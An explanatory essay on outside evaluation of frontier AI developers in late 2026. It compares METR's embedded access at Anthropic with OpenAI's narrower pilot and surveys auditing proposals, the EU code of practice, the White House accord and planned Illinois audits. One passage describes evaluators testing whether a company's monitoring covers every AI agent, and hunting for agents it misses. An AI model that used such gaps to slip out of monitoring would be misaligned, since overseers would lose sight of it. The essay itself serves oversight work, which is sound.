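In September 2026 Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

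Anthropic brought in outside evaluators for a reason close to the builders' argument, that a company knows more about its own systems than outsiders do. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the aim as closing the gap between the evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes Anthropic's comparison with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

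OpenAI's version began a month later and is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and documents | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors use | Varies with the assessment; Transluce sees only what OpenAI has approved in advance |
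| Staff | Employees are encouraged to talk freely | OpenAI selects whom Apollo may speak to |
| What the company may withhold | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of model architecture | From Apollo, anything it judges technically infeasible to share, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
| Publication | No approval needed, but limited redactions | Assessors publish after a period for dealing with problems |

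Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that these terms are too restrictive for the assessments to count as independent. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much narrower than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but thinks the assessors are well chosen and the work worthwhile. The pilot still goes well beyond testing a finished product. According to ITPro, assessors can get source code, training data and unfinished models when an evaluation needs them, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

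Unlike a safety inspector, Goodfire will help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour during training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This work could make the models safer, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge later whether its own corrections had worked.

Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff may absorb the staff's assumptions along with their unwritten knowledge. Anthropic's agreement keeps the METR team's information from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. This protects secrets, but leaves fewer colleagues who can warn the team if it has adopted the staff's assumptions.

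One safeguard would be for developers to commit to their safety claims before outsiders start testing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state these claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. For example, a company might claim that its monitoring covers every agent working on its software. An evaluator could look for agents that the monitoring misses, and would know in advance what result counted against the company. However, a hazard nobody has thought of will not appear in any claim. OpenAI has also published priorities for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include giving developers time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

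### Proposals and law in late 2026

Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to divide the work, and most combine more than one of the three positions. Stein and colleagues favour outside analysis by the state for the most dangerous matters. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could audit a company's governance and security, and test models through the same interface customers use. Stein and colleagues based this division on how sensitive the information is, how uncertain the risks are and how much outsiders could be harmed. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The British institute already does some of this work, but it depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

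*Frontier AI Auditing* leans towards second-order oversight, since its auditors would examine the company as a whole and check its claims about safety. It defines four AI Assurance Levels by how much auditors take on trust. At the lowest level, which was the best practice when the proposal appeared in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. At the next level, they see more confidential information and pay more attention to the whole organisation. The paper calls for leading developers to reach this level soon, and METR's access at Anthropic seems to be a step in that direction. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the paper describes neither of the top two levels as feasible yet.

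The proposal also calls for a body to judge auditors' competence and honesty, much as FAA officials judge designees. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them change, which can happen within weeks if the developer alters the model.

European law comes closest to requiring an independent check. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 offers them one way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find an evaluator after searching. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but developers who don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the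 power to fine companies that break them.

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Under the accord, builders do most of the safety analysis and outsiders judge how well they do it, but the accord has no legal force. OpenAI has cited its embedded assessments as part of keeping its promise, although they offer less access than Altman had promised earlier. Illinois is due to require outside audits from 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced today's leading models several times.

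| Arrangement | Closest position | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own tests and risk reports | Builders should do the analysis | Normal practice |
| White House accord | Builders do it, with outsiders judging them | Signed, voluntary |
| Assurance levels | Outsiders judge the company and check its claims | Proposal; current audits reach the lower levels |
| Public testing bodies | Outsiders should do part of the analysis | Britain has one, which needs developers' cooperation |
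| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work alongside the builder | Running at Anthropic and, with less access, at OpenAI |
| EU code of practice | Outsiders test as well as the builder | In force for signatories, with fines behind the Act's duties |
| Illinois audits | Outsiders judge the company | Due from 2028 |

The EU code's exception for developers who can't find an evaluator reflects how few organisations can do this work. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and it examined four developers in its pilot. A mistaken assumption by METR about how AI agents behave could affect the outside assessments of several competing companies. Fifteen or twenty capable evaluators would reduce that risk, especially if some came from fields such as aviation or medicine. But they would need people who can read a training log, and the AI companies want to hire the same people.
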